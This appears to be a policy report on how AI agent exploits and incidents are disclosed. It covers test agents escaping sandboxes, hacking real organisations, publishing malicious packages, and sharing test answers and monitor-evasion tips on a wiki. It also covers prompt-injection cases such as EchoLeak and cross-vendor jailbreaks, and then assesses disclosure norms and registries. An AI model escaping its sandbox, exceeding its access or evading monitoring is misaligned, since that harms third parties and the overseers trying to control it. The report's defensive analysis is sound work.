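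OpenAI did quickly report the flaw that agents had used to take over the Artifactory server. Its responders discovered the takeover on 5 July, and the company told JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, about the flaw on 6 July. Coordinated disclosure worked as intended, with a clear recipient and an established procedure. There was no equivalent recipient for the news that a developer's test agents were cooperating with each other and getting onto the internet. The report to JFrog didn't stop the agents, because they found a different flaw within days of the tests resuming on 7 July.

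Other services had to wait longer for word. The agents had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services. OpenAI (2026) described these accounts in a 28 July update to its first public notice and said it would continue to notify the owners of such services directly.

### Anthropic checks its own tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for the same problem in its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's post, and stopped all such tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each one, a Claude model had reached the internet through a test environment that was supposed to have no connection and had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest incident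 dated from April.

Anthropic notified its testing partner, Irregular, and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published its account on the 30th. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic gave notice quickly, within three days of discovery and over a weekend. But the oldest break-in was by then about three months old, and Anthropic might not have looked for it if OpenAI had kept quiet.

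In one of the incidents, the model published a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, but the model had registered with a disposable email address, so PyPI had no obvious way to trace the package to Anthropic. If the account had named a responsible company, as the proposals for identity binding would require, Anthropic could have heard about the package that day.

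While gathering records for outside reviewers in August, Anthropic found a set of tests that its first search had left out, and in them a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests of a Claude model on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Only Anthropic's review has a documented link to OpenAI's post, but it is the clearest example in these cases of one firm's warning helping another. The warning concerned a type of failure, and Anthropic didn't need the technical details to know where to look.

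### The German wiki

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, had received about 20 edits in the decade before OpenAI's agents began editing it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents first wrote to it on 24 May 2026, according to tbreak, and made more than 15,000 edits over the following weeks. They used its pages to exchange test answers and advice on avoiding human monitoring.

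A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and took them for spam. Business Today (2026) describes how the moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time. About half of the accounts had names that alluded to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The names were a clue about whom to contact, though anyone can choose such a name.

The public heard about it three months later from outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale. They had found the edits in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity. They gave their report to Reuters, which published its story on 4 September. OpenAI complained that both Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report beforehand. In ordinary vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately first, so that step was missing here too.

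Accounts differ on when OpenAI found out. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI officials "learned of the incident weeks ago" but kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that attempts to widen the company's investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and didn't belong in that report.

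OpenAI may have known about the activity before August. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the edits stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and that the researchers concluded employees had probably seen the wiki and shut the agents down. If they were right, somebody at OpenAI knew by about the end of June, since tbreak places the activity in May and June. This inference rests on server logs, which don't show how far up the company the news went. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September and argued that the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such behaviour, but its statement didn't say when the company found out.

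Two members of Congress had already written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to tell them whether it knew of similar cases. On 2 September, two days before the Reuters story, Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called the company's 31 August reply insufficient. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when.

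Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters in a follow-up on 9 September that OpenAI had not contacted him. OpenAI didn't directly answer when Reuters asked whether it was contacting site owners.

Outsiders kept finding more sites that the agents had reached. Nolan's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reported some within a week, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers searching for others. A month after the first story, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced the results of its own investigation. It had found unapproved edits and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, all by agents that it believes OpenAI operated (Bot Mutiny, *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis*,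 2026). The agents' traffic may also have contributed to a partial outage in May. Wikimedia is a large foundation with its own engineers, and it still took until October to connect that outage with OpenAI, so the owner of a small dormant wiki had little chance of making such a connection alone.

The moderator's complaint in early June could have made a difference if there had been somewhere to send it. About a week earlier, OpenAI's internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages on Artifactory. A second report of the same behavior, from an outside website, would have been harder to treat as a quirk of one server, and it would have arrived more than a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI might still have carried on, as it did after the alert of 27 June, but the complaint would also have given other site owners something specific to look for.

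### How long notice took

The table gives the dates for each case, with Anthropic's three July disclosures on a separate line.

| Case | Activity began | First detected | First private notice to those affected | First public notice | Source of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx | 26 Aug 2025, 6:32 pm | 8:30 pm the same day | Not known | 8:30 pm the same day | A user |
| ClawHub | 27 Jan 2026 | By 1 Feb | Not known | 1–3 Feb | Security firm |
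| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July | 20 July | 16 July (victim), 21 July (OpenAI) | The victim |
| Anthropic's tests | April 2026 (earliest) | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic's own search |
| DseWiki | 24 May 2026 | 2 June, as spam | None by 9 Sept, according to the host | 4 Sept | Moderator, then outside researchers |

Apart from Anthropic's tests, where detection took months, somebody noticed each incident within hours or days. The longer delays came in getting word from that person to someone who could identify the cause or warn others. A shared channel could shorten those delays, and the wiki is the strongest case for one. Anthropic's experience also suggests that a warning can lead a firm to detect a problem it didn't know it had.

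These four cases can't show how often firms stay silent, because all four became public. The sample leaves out any incident that two companies settled privately or that nobody reported. The dates for OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach come largely from OpenAI, and the claim that its officials held back news of the wiki incident comes from unnamed people. The cases also can't show how much time operators would have to warn each other in a real outbreak, because no operator's agent passed an exploit to another operator's agent in any of them.

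## Do the norms for disclosing software flaws fit agent exploits?

Coordinated disclosure suited the flaw that OpenAI reported to JFrog. But it assumes that one vendor is responsible for the flaw and can reproduce it, that a patch will remove it, and that attackers won't exploit it before the patch is out. Some agent exploits fit these assumptions well and others hardly at all.

### The usual procedure

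A researcher who finds a flaw can go to the vendor directly or ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or CERT/CC's staff are busy. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor and sets an embargo, typically 45 days from the first attempt at contact. The vendor works on a patch, and CERT/CC helps test it and notify "downstream" vendors, whose own products contain the flawed one. A week or two before publication, the vendor and the researcher get a draft of the advisory to comment on. If the vendor never answers, CERT/CC tries to warn the downstream vendors anyway, sends a reminder, and publishes.

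CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 45-day disclosure deadline that applies whether or not a patch exists. It explains that researchers who see no responsible route to publication often feel they have to publish on their own to force the vendor to act. It also says that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation, so a shorter limit wouldn't help much.

Other groups have set different time limits. Google Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, follows a *90+30 policy*. Vendors get 90 days to produce a patch, and if they do, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details, to give users time to install it. Google Project Zero (2019) counted only 10 extensions in 2,103 cases, in an FAQ it has since updated. The open-source security lists allow an embargo of at most 14 days, according to Greg Dahlman (2026),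 who posts on one of them.

Disclosure timetables shorten when there is evidence that attackers are already using a flaw. Project Zero cuts its deadline from 90 days to seven. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* lists active exploitation as a reason to publish early, along with a vendor that doesn't respond or denies the flaw exists. Once attackers are using a flaw, an embargo mostly keeps information from defenders. A spreading exploit would be in active use from the first confirmed case, so long embargoes matter for agent flaws that researchers find before attackers do, but have little bearing on an outbreak.

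There is less agreement about what an early notice should contain. CERT/CC advises "Don't tease", because a skilled person who learns that a feature has a flaw can often find it. Project Zero, by contrast, is testing early public notices (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the affected vendor and product and says when the deadline expires. The notices omit technical details, and CyberScoop quotes a description of them as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The trial began in July 2025, and Project Zero was still adding entries to its *Reporting Transparency* page in November 2026.

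A notice like Google's gives an operator nothing to act on, though. For some agent exploits, a general warning like the one in the mind-virus study could be more useful, without hinting at details it withholds.

### When several vendors share a flaw

Each additional vendor makes an embargo harder to manage, since everyone has to wait for the slowest and any of them can leak. Project Zero waited 216 days on Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in processors from several manufacturers, which was among its longest waits. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) covers such cases and, according to HackerOne's summary, advises vendors to build relationships beforehand, use a coordinator where appropriate, and respond quickly if somebody publishes early.

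Before publishing a flaw, CERT/CC generally informs anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products turn out not to be vulnerable. This practice would be valuable for agent exploits. A vendor of ordinary software can usually check whether it uses the flawed component, but an AI developer can't tell whether a given text will exploit its model without testing the model on that text, so it needs the report to find out whether its model is vulnerable.

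### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's email and files. An outsider could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would later follow them and leak private data without the user clicking on anything. The attack got past several defences, including Microsoft's filter for prompt injections, according to *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the flaw.

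Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, Information Security Buzz reports. On 11 June, Microsoft published an advisory for the flaw (CVE-2025-32711), rated it critical, and told customers they didn't need to do anything, according to SecurityWeek. Nobody had found any sign of real attacks.

All four assumptions held. Microsoft alone ran the product, the researchers had a working demonstration, the fix reached every customer at once, and attackers apparently never found the flaw. Attackers also can't download a fix made on the vendor's servers and study what it changed, as they can with an ordinary patch.

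However, at least 131 days passed between the report and publication, and the fix itself may have missed a 90-day deadline. The outcome depended partly on Aim Labs' patience. A coordinator that held to a 45-day deadline would have had to describe an unpatched flaw in a very widely used email assistant.

The success was also limited to one attack. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw in Copilot itself, found in February 2024. A malicious email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, though the user still had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim Labs had a version that needed no click. Investigators would want the change logs for Copilot's defences to judge whether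 the latest patch is adequate, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). A "no action required" advisory is also little help to the maker of another email assistant.

### One pattern, three developers

In October 2025 Aonan Guan, a security engineer, reported a flaw to Anthropic in Claude Code Security Review, an agent that checks proposed changes to software on GitHub. The agent would obey instructions hidden in the title of a change and could be made to reveal secret keys. Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University got the same kind of attack to work on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. All three companies confirmed the findings and paid for them, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Anthropic paid $100, GitHub $500 and Google $1,337.

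The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier. Anthropic had rated the flaw in its agent 9.4 out of 10 for severity, and it added to the security advice in its documentation. An operator still running an old version had no particular reason to reread that documentation.

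Guan had to approach each company separately, and none of these arrangements made anyone responsible for warning the makers of other agents. He thinks the pattern probably applies to any agent that reads untrusted text and has access to secrets and tools, and he mentions email agents. That would cover the freight broker's agent, whose developer could have learned of the pattern when Guan published in April 2026, about six months after he reported it to Anthropic.

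By then the companies had made only partial repairs. Google had added more warnings to the model's instructions, and Anthropic had blocked one of the tools the attack used. Guan says the attack on Anthropic's agent still works in principle with different wording, although he didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix. Publication normally follows a patch or puts pressure on a vendor that hasn't produced one. This case fit neither situation very well, because each vendor had partly fixed the problem but the attack pattern remained usable.

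The coordinator CERT/CC has tried to handle a similar problem. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) concerns prompts that let users bypass a model's safety rules. Almost the same wording worked on services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, DeepSeek, X and Mistral, and one of the two jailbreaks also worked on Meta's. CERT/CC notified five of these companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, 17 days before publishing on 25 April.

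The note lists seven vendors and records no statement from six of them. The list may be incomplete, since according to the note's text various vendors had provided statements and changed their services, and there is no entry for Microsoft. When a jailbreak affected only ChatGPT a few months earlier, OpenAI mitigated it and supplied a statement, which CERT/CC's Christopher Cullen included in his note. Vendors may have felt less responsible when seven other companies had the same problem, but CERT/CC also considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, which would explain the silence just as well. CERT/CC did at least get one report to seven competitors, which no bug bounty had done for Guan's report.

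### A fault that comes and goes

GitHub first told Guan that it "could not reproduce" his finding. Vendors say this about ordinary bugs too, but for those the cause is usually a difference in versions or settings that the two sides can track down. A model may follow an injected instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next, even when nothing has changed. The vendor of a hosted model may also change it between the report and the test, and the researcher would have no way to see which version answered.

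One remedy is to report how often an exploit works. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, organisers of a trial asked participants for statistically valid reports of flaws in a model, and an independent panel dealt with disputes. The vendor then has to decide what success rate is low enough, which patches don't normally require. Suppose a fix cuts an injection's success rate from 60 percent to 5 percent. This is a poor fix for theft, because an attacker can send more emails. It could be enough against a spreading exploit, since the outbreak dies out if each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average. A disclosure process that waits for the rate to reach zero would not accept such a fix, and might never finish.

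### Is prompt injection a vulnerability?

Advisories, CVE identifiers and disclosure deadlines all exist for vulnerabilities, so it matters whether an agent exploit counts as one. GitHub and DeepSeek played down reports for opposite reasons. GitHub classified Guan's finding as a known architectural limitation, while DeepSeek told CERT/CC that a reported jailbreak was a traditional one "rather than an architectural-level vulnerability".

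The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has made the best argument for GitHub's position. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares the problem with an attack on databases in which text typed into a form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent that attack by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, so filters and training can only try to impose one on top of the underlying technology. The agency prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that a less privileged outsider can trick into using its privileges. The Record quotes the agency's view that prompt injection will remain "a residual risk" and that no product can fully remove it. Guan, who has a strong interest in having his findings taken seriously, agrees that the injection "is not a bug" but text the agent is supposed to process.

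If that's right, issuing a separate advisory for every successful injection would produce an endless list, and marking each one "fixed" would be misleading. Operators would do better to assume that their agents can be fooled and give them fewer privileges.

The opposing argument is that an injection can do the same damage as a conventional exploit. The Next Web points out that a stolen access token is just as useful to a thief whether it came from an injection or a memory bug. Without an advisory, security teams can't look up the flaw and their scanning software can't flag it. Vendors also handle injections inconsistently, since Microsoft gave EchoLeak, a prompt injection, a CVE identifier and its highest severity rating.

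Reports about agents also often involve an ordinary software bug. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, which ran certain built-in tasks when the user clicked. It didn't check whether the click was real, so another browser extension could fake one and have Claude read the user's Gmail. The fix is to check that the click is real, which doesn't require understanding how language models work.

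The disagreement looks smaller once we separate the model from the product. Models can be persuaded to do things they shouldn't, and an embargo on that ongoing hazard would be pointless. But a particular product that gives such a model access to secret keys and a way to send them out has a vendor, a version number and a possible fix, even if the fix is only to remove a tool. Amazon, for instance, dealt with one leak in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links. The usual disclosure norms suit such products reasonably well, but not the text of a spreading exploit, which is more like a malware sample than a flaw. Antivirus companies exchange samples without waiting for a patch, and the text that B blocked should probably be shared in a similar way.

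### Who passes a report on?

In 2024 Householder and others at CERT/CC described lessons from coordinating the disclosure of flaws in machine-learning systems, and CERT/CC began to fit such flaws into its existing procedures. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and others (2025), proposed standard flaw reports, legal protection for outside researchers, and a centre to coordinate disclosure across developers.

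The fullest picture of current practice comes from *FLARE-AI* (June 2026), in which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 ways of reporting an AI flaw or incident. Four were forms for the products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the others came from coordinators, public databases and similar bodies. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including seven AI developers, between June and August 2025. Some of the researchers among these experts tested an early version of a new form by reporting real flaws they had found.

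Longpre and colleagues found "little evidence" that developers make the reports they receive public or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw, although three of the four developer forms come with some process for sharing and coordination. The survey relied on forms, published policies and what people said, so it couldn't rule out private exchanges between security teams. Still, several of the people consulted worked at these companies and could have mentioned such exchanges. Longpre and colleagues suspect that competition is part of the reason for the apparent lack of sharing.

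As a result, the person who finds a flaw has to report it to everyone affected. Researchers repeatedly asked the team where to report flaws that involved several developers, and the answer was often to fill in several overlapping forms. Many didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even more hadn't heard of CERT/CC. A haulage firm that had blocked a strange email would presumably know less about where to report it.

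Developers do sometimes examine each other's agents. Microsoft's threat researchers found that another of Anthropic's GitHub tools, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could expose secrets when it processed untrusted text. But a company gets credit for finding a flaw in a rival's product, whereas passing on a report about its own product means telling a rival that the product had the same flaw.

FLARE-AI is also the name of a demonstration form the team built. It has six required fields, and the reporter can send the finished report to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. The form suggests recipients if the reporter names a model, and it keeps no copy by default. It would have saved Guan some work and might have brought his pattern to developers he never thought of. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes, and Longpre and colleagues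 list that as future work. They also acknowledge that distributing unpatched flaws widely could help attackers. Because the form makes it easy to notify thirty companies, a reporter could easily end an embargo by accident, so somebody would still have to decide which flaws should go to only a few.

### Protection for outside researchers

Researchers who test other people's systems risk being sued or prosecuted. A safe harbour is meant to remove that risk for those who act in good faith. US copyright law has some limited exemptions for security research. Otherwise, protection depends largely on the terms each company sets for its bug bounty, and those can be narrow. Google recognises four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme. Anthropic's bounty for model safety began as invitation-only. Anonymity would also protect researchers, but only three of the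 12 channels in the FLARE-AI survey allow it.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Cathedral, a security startup, disagreed about what such terms permit. Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken Anthropic's bug bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

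The vendor in this dispute both wrote the rules and judged whether Cathedral had kept them. CERT/CC recommends asking a neutral third party when a disclosure goes off plan, and a response team for agents could offer that service. Agents also create a problem that older safe harbours didn't have to cover. A human tester decides whether to open a salary file, but an agent may open it before any person has considered the question, much as the test agents at OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their limits earlier in the year. A safe harbour for this kind of research would need to define what supervision counts as good faith. Otherwise, cautious researchers will stay away and less cautious ones will claim its protection for whatever their agents do.

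### Embargoes under pressure

An embargo works only if nobody else finds the flaw before it ends. CERT/CC has long warned that these agreements depend on what adversaries and other researchers do, since they never signed them. AI has made embargoes riskier. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who argues that leading models can now find exploitable flaws on their own at unprecedented speed and scale. Two researchers using similar models may well find the same flaw in the same week.

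This seems to have happened to Linux in the spring of 2026. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that people outside an embargo independently found and published the same class of flaw within hours. No Linux distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. If a model can also turn a patch into an attack in half an hour, as the article's title suggests, Project Zero's extra 30 days protect only those who install patches almost at once. Agents that run on a developer's servers largely avoid this problem, but programs such as OpenClaw, which people run on their own machines, don't.

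Dahlman raises the possibility that embargoed flaws could leak through the AI models that researchers consult about them. Many providers train on their users' conversations by default. He thinks a 14-day embargo is too short for that to matter, because training a model takes longer. That reasoning is weaker for a 216-day embargo, which may leave enough time to train one.

In October 2026 an embargo failed in the older way, through an early leak. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, and the project released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, since many people feared that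 attackers with AI would be faster than the fixes. Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks only on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. It's hard to say how much of that was due to the precautions. But limiting access was a crude measure that worked against any version of the attack, and an operator can likewise disconnect an agent from its email before anyone has explained the exploit.

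Anthropic and OpenAI withheld even more detail on 5 December 2026. They announced jointly that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They didn't name the algorithms or reveal their methods, but said that the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected and that they would both switch to those standards sooner than planned.

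By CERT/CC's advice, this announcement was a large tease, because it told every capable mathematician and every owner of a strong model that there was something to find. There was still a case for it, because no single vendor could patch the flaw, and organisations replace cryptography slowly and needed a reason to start. They could also act without knowing the method, since the replacement already existed. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Until then, outsiders had to take the companies' word for it. For an agent exploit, a trusted body could likewise check the evidence in private, and operators would receive only the instructions. But this would have to happen within hours, and two companies that found the same weaknesses independently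 can't be confident that a third won't find them too.

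## What should a report of an agent exploit contain, and which registries could hold it?

A body that checks an exploit in private usually has to get the evidence from the operator whose agent was exploited. How much it should ask for depends on whether it wants to reconstruct the attack or warn other firms. Most of the published work is about reconstruction.

### Evidence for an investigator

The most detailed list of what to report about attacks on agents comes from a paper edited by Anastasia Pustozerova and Kathrin Grosse. Its other authors are the 23 experts who supplied the input, from universities, standards groups and companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm. Each wrote about their own specialty, and the paper mentions no survey, interviews or vote. It also notes that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every part. The list is informed opinion, and the editors call it preliminary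 and don't test it on a real case.

The list has 17 elements, based on the observation that an agent goes wrong over a series of steps, whereas an older AI system may fail on a single input. The report should therefore record the agent's steps. For firm A, the freight broker, it would include the messages between the agent and its users, the model's written reasoning, all the data the agent read or changed, and the source of any outside data. Reads and writes to memory matter a great deal here, because investigators can use the record of when the agent saved the malicious passage to trace it back to the email.

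Two elements concern autonomy: how much the agent could do alone by design, and how much it did alone in this incident. A's settings might require a person to approve every outgoing email, but if the staff approve without reading, the agent is in effect working alone. The list also separates the tools the agent had from the ones it called, and includes the exact inputs and responses for each call. Other elements cover the identity the agent used for each action and the chain of delegation, meaning which person or agent started the task and who passed it on. The last group covers the planned arrangement of agents, the ones that took part, the protocols they used and every message between them.

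Pustozerova and colleagues compare this with an earlier framework, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan. It borrows from accident investigation in fields like aviation and sorts causes into three kinds. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from its task, tools and surroundings. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. In A's case, a missing filter would be a system factor, the malicious email would be a contextual factor, and the agent's cognitive error was treating the passage as an instruction.

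Pustozerova and colleagues class the earlier framework as one for non-security incidents, which is a little unfair, since the framework uses prompt injection as a main example and EchoLeak as its case study. But a report of a spreading exploit needs the items they add: memory access, delegation and trust between components, and communication among agents.

Ezell and his co-authors would include redacted logs, the exact model and system version, harmless settings and a description of the tools in the report itself. The company would keep the full logs and training records and show them to investigators on request. Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish logging from disclosure, but leave open where to draw the line. Ezell's division is a good starting point for a response team, because the team can begin work without taking custody of A's entire mailbox.

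The evidence still has to exist when the team asks for it. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues noted that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing. Pustozerova and colleagues worry that even the six-month minimum that EU law sets for keeping logs could run out before anyone recognises a slow compromise.

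### What a warning needs

A warning doesn't need most of this, but it does need some things that neither list emphasises. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user accessed the model, for instance through a website or inside another company's product. Of these details, most forms cover only the model's name. Recipients also said it was critical to know whether the reporter had gone public or was about to, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms included this question.

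*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) proposes a minimum record for coding agents that have more power than their task requires. The record includes the change in authority or controls that would fix the problem, "not only a new alert rule", and proof that somebody made the change and checked it. Both fields would be useful in a warning, since an operator that learns of an exploit but not what to switch off may be no safer.

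For a spreading exploit, the report form should also include a list of everyone the agent contacted after it read the malicious text. An investigator could work this out from the logs, but it is the first thing a response team needs.

The form also has to suit people who aren't investigators. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. At firm B, the reporter might be a dispatcher with a screenshot. Longpre and colleagues count 53 fields, 15 of them required, in a form from MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs several security catalogues. A dispatcher would probably give up on that form, so it would be better to ask for the message, the time, the product and a phone number, and have the team collect the rest.

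### The existing registries

Security software already reads the CVE list, which MITRE runs for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The list has hundreds of thousands of entries, some of them for agent flaws. Besides EchoLeak, Pustozerova and colleagues mention entries for GitHub Copilot and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. A bug in A's agent software that let any email write to the agent's memory could get a CVE identifier, but the text that travelled from A to B could not.

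MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS now has monthly releases, an easier way for outsiders to propose entries, and a new type of rapid report on major events. Monthly releases are still slow for sharing information during an outbreak.

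Confidential reports can go to MITRE's AI Incident Sharing scheme, whose website opened in September 2024. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) describes the scheme as a way for trusted contributors to exchange anonymised data on real incidents. MITRE says anyone can submit. According to IT Brew (2024), organisations that submit data get membership in return, which gives them access to the shared data.

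The structure of the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) would suit an outbreak because one vulnerability can have many reports, so each new victim could add one. But *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) found that AVID held only 40 public vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and focused on the development of AI systems rather than their use.

Two larger collections record harm and rely heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026, after adding 148 in three months (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The OECD's monitor, which software compiles from news articles, listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November, including a recent one about AI-generated influencers in shopping scams. This breadth is useful for studying trends, but B's blocked email would never make the news, and an operator searching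 for prompt injections would have to sort through many unrelated entries.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a newer catalogue that covers only agents. Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidate events from 17 kinds of source and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records. Every record has a source, a verbatim quotation, and labels for how the problem entered the system, what the agent could do and how autonomous it was. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels while doing so. Kumar and colleagues found that the general databases don't require this information. The AI Incident Database has optional fields for some of it.

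Even this registry depends on what people choose to publish. Of the 487 records, 285 are flaws that someone disclosed or attacks that researchers demonstrated, and only five of those involved real harm. Within the main group of 336, a single security blog was the first source for 75, so agents would look noticeably safer if its author had not published them.

| Registry | Where entries come from | Who checks them | How operators get them | What it could hold of a spreading exploit |
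|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Anyone, through a vendor or another body that assigns numbers | The body that assigns the number | Public list and scanning software | A product bug that the exploit uses |
| MITRE ATLAS | Anyone can propose an entry | MITRE | Public site, updated monthly | The technique, and later a case study |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Anyone can submit | MITRE, which also anonymises them | Members only | The confidential report |
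| AVID | Contributors | Its maintainers | Public site | The flaw, with each sighting attached |
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, largely of news reports | Its editors | Public site | A record of the press coverage |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Mostly software | Public site | A record of the press coverage |
| Agent Incident Registry | The curators' own searches | Two people | Public site | One record for the whole campaign |

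MITRE's sharing scheme is the best place today for a full report of a spreading exploit, with a CVE entry for any product bug and an ATLAS entry for the technique. The information would then be in three places, and firm C would have to know to look there. It would also be hard to tell how far the exploit had spread. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. Kumar and colleagues count a campaign once, which avoids inflating the totals but doesn't show how many firms it has reached.

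### Why matching is hard

Suppose B reports its blocked email, and C wants to know whether it has received the same one. If the email had carried a malicious file, B could have shared the file's hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for every identical copy. C's software could then search for the hash, and nobody could rebuild the file from it. Changing a single byte of the file changes the hash, so attackers can evade this check, but they have to keep the program working.

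Attackers can word an injected instruction in any way the model understands. They can translate it, make it more polite or put it in a picture. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) argues that analysts should label injections by what the attacker wants the agent to do. He divides an injection into seven components, including the innocent-looking document that carries it, the method used to hide it, and the channel through which stolen data leaves. Two attacks with the same labels count as the same technique even if they have no words in common.

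This works between firms only if their analysts independently choose the same labels. McHugh gives rules to reduce disagreement but doesn't measure how much remains. His best evidence that labels help comes from other researchers, who raised GPT-5's detection of jailbreaks from 65.9 to 78 percent by giving it a different set of labels.

Searching for an exploit's text is useful in an outbreak, at least until the attacker releases a new version. A registry should also record features that stay the same when the attacker rewrites the text.

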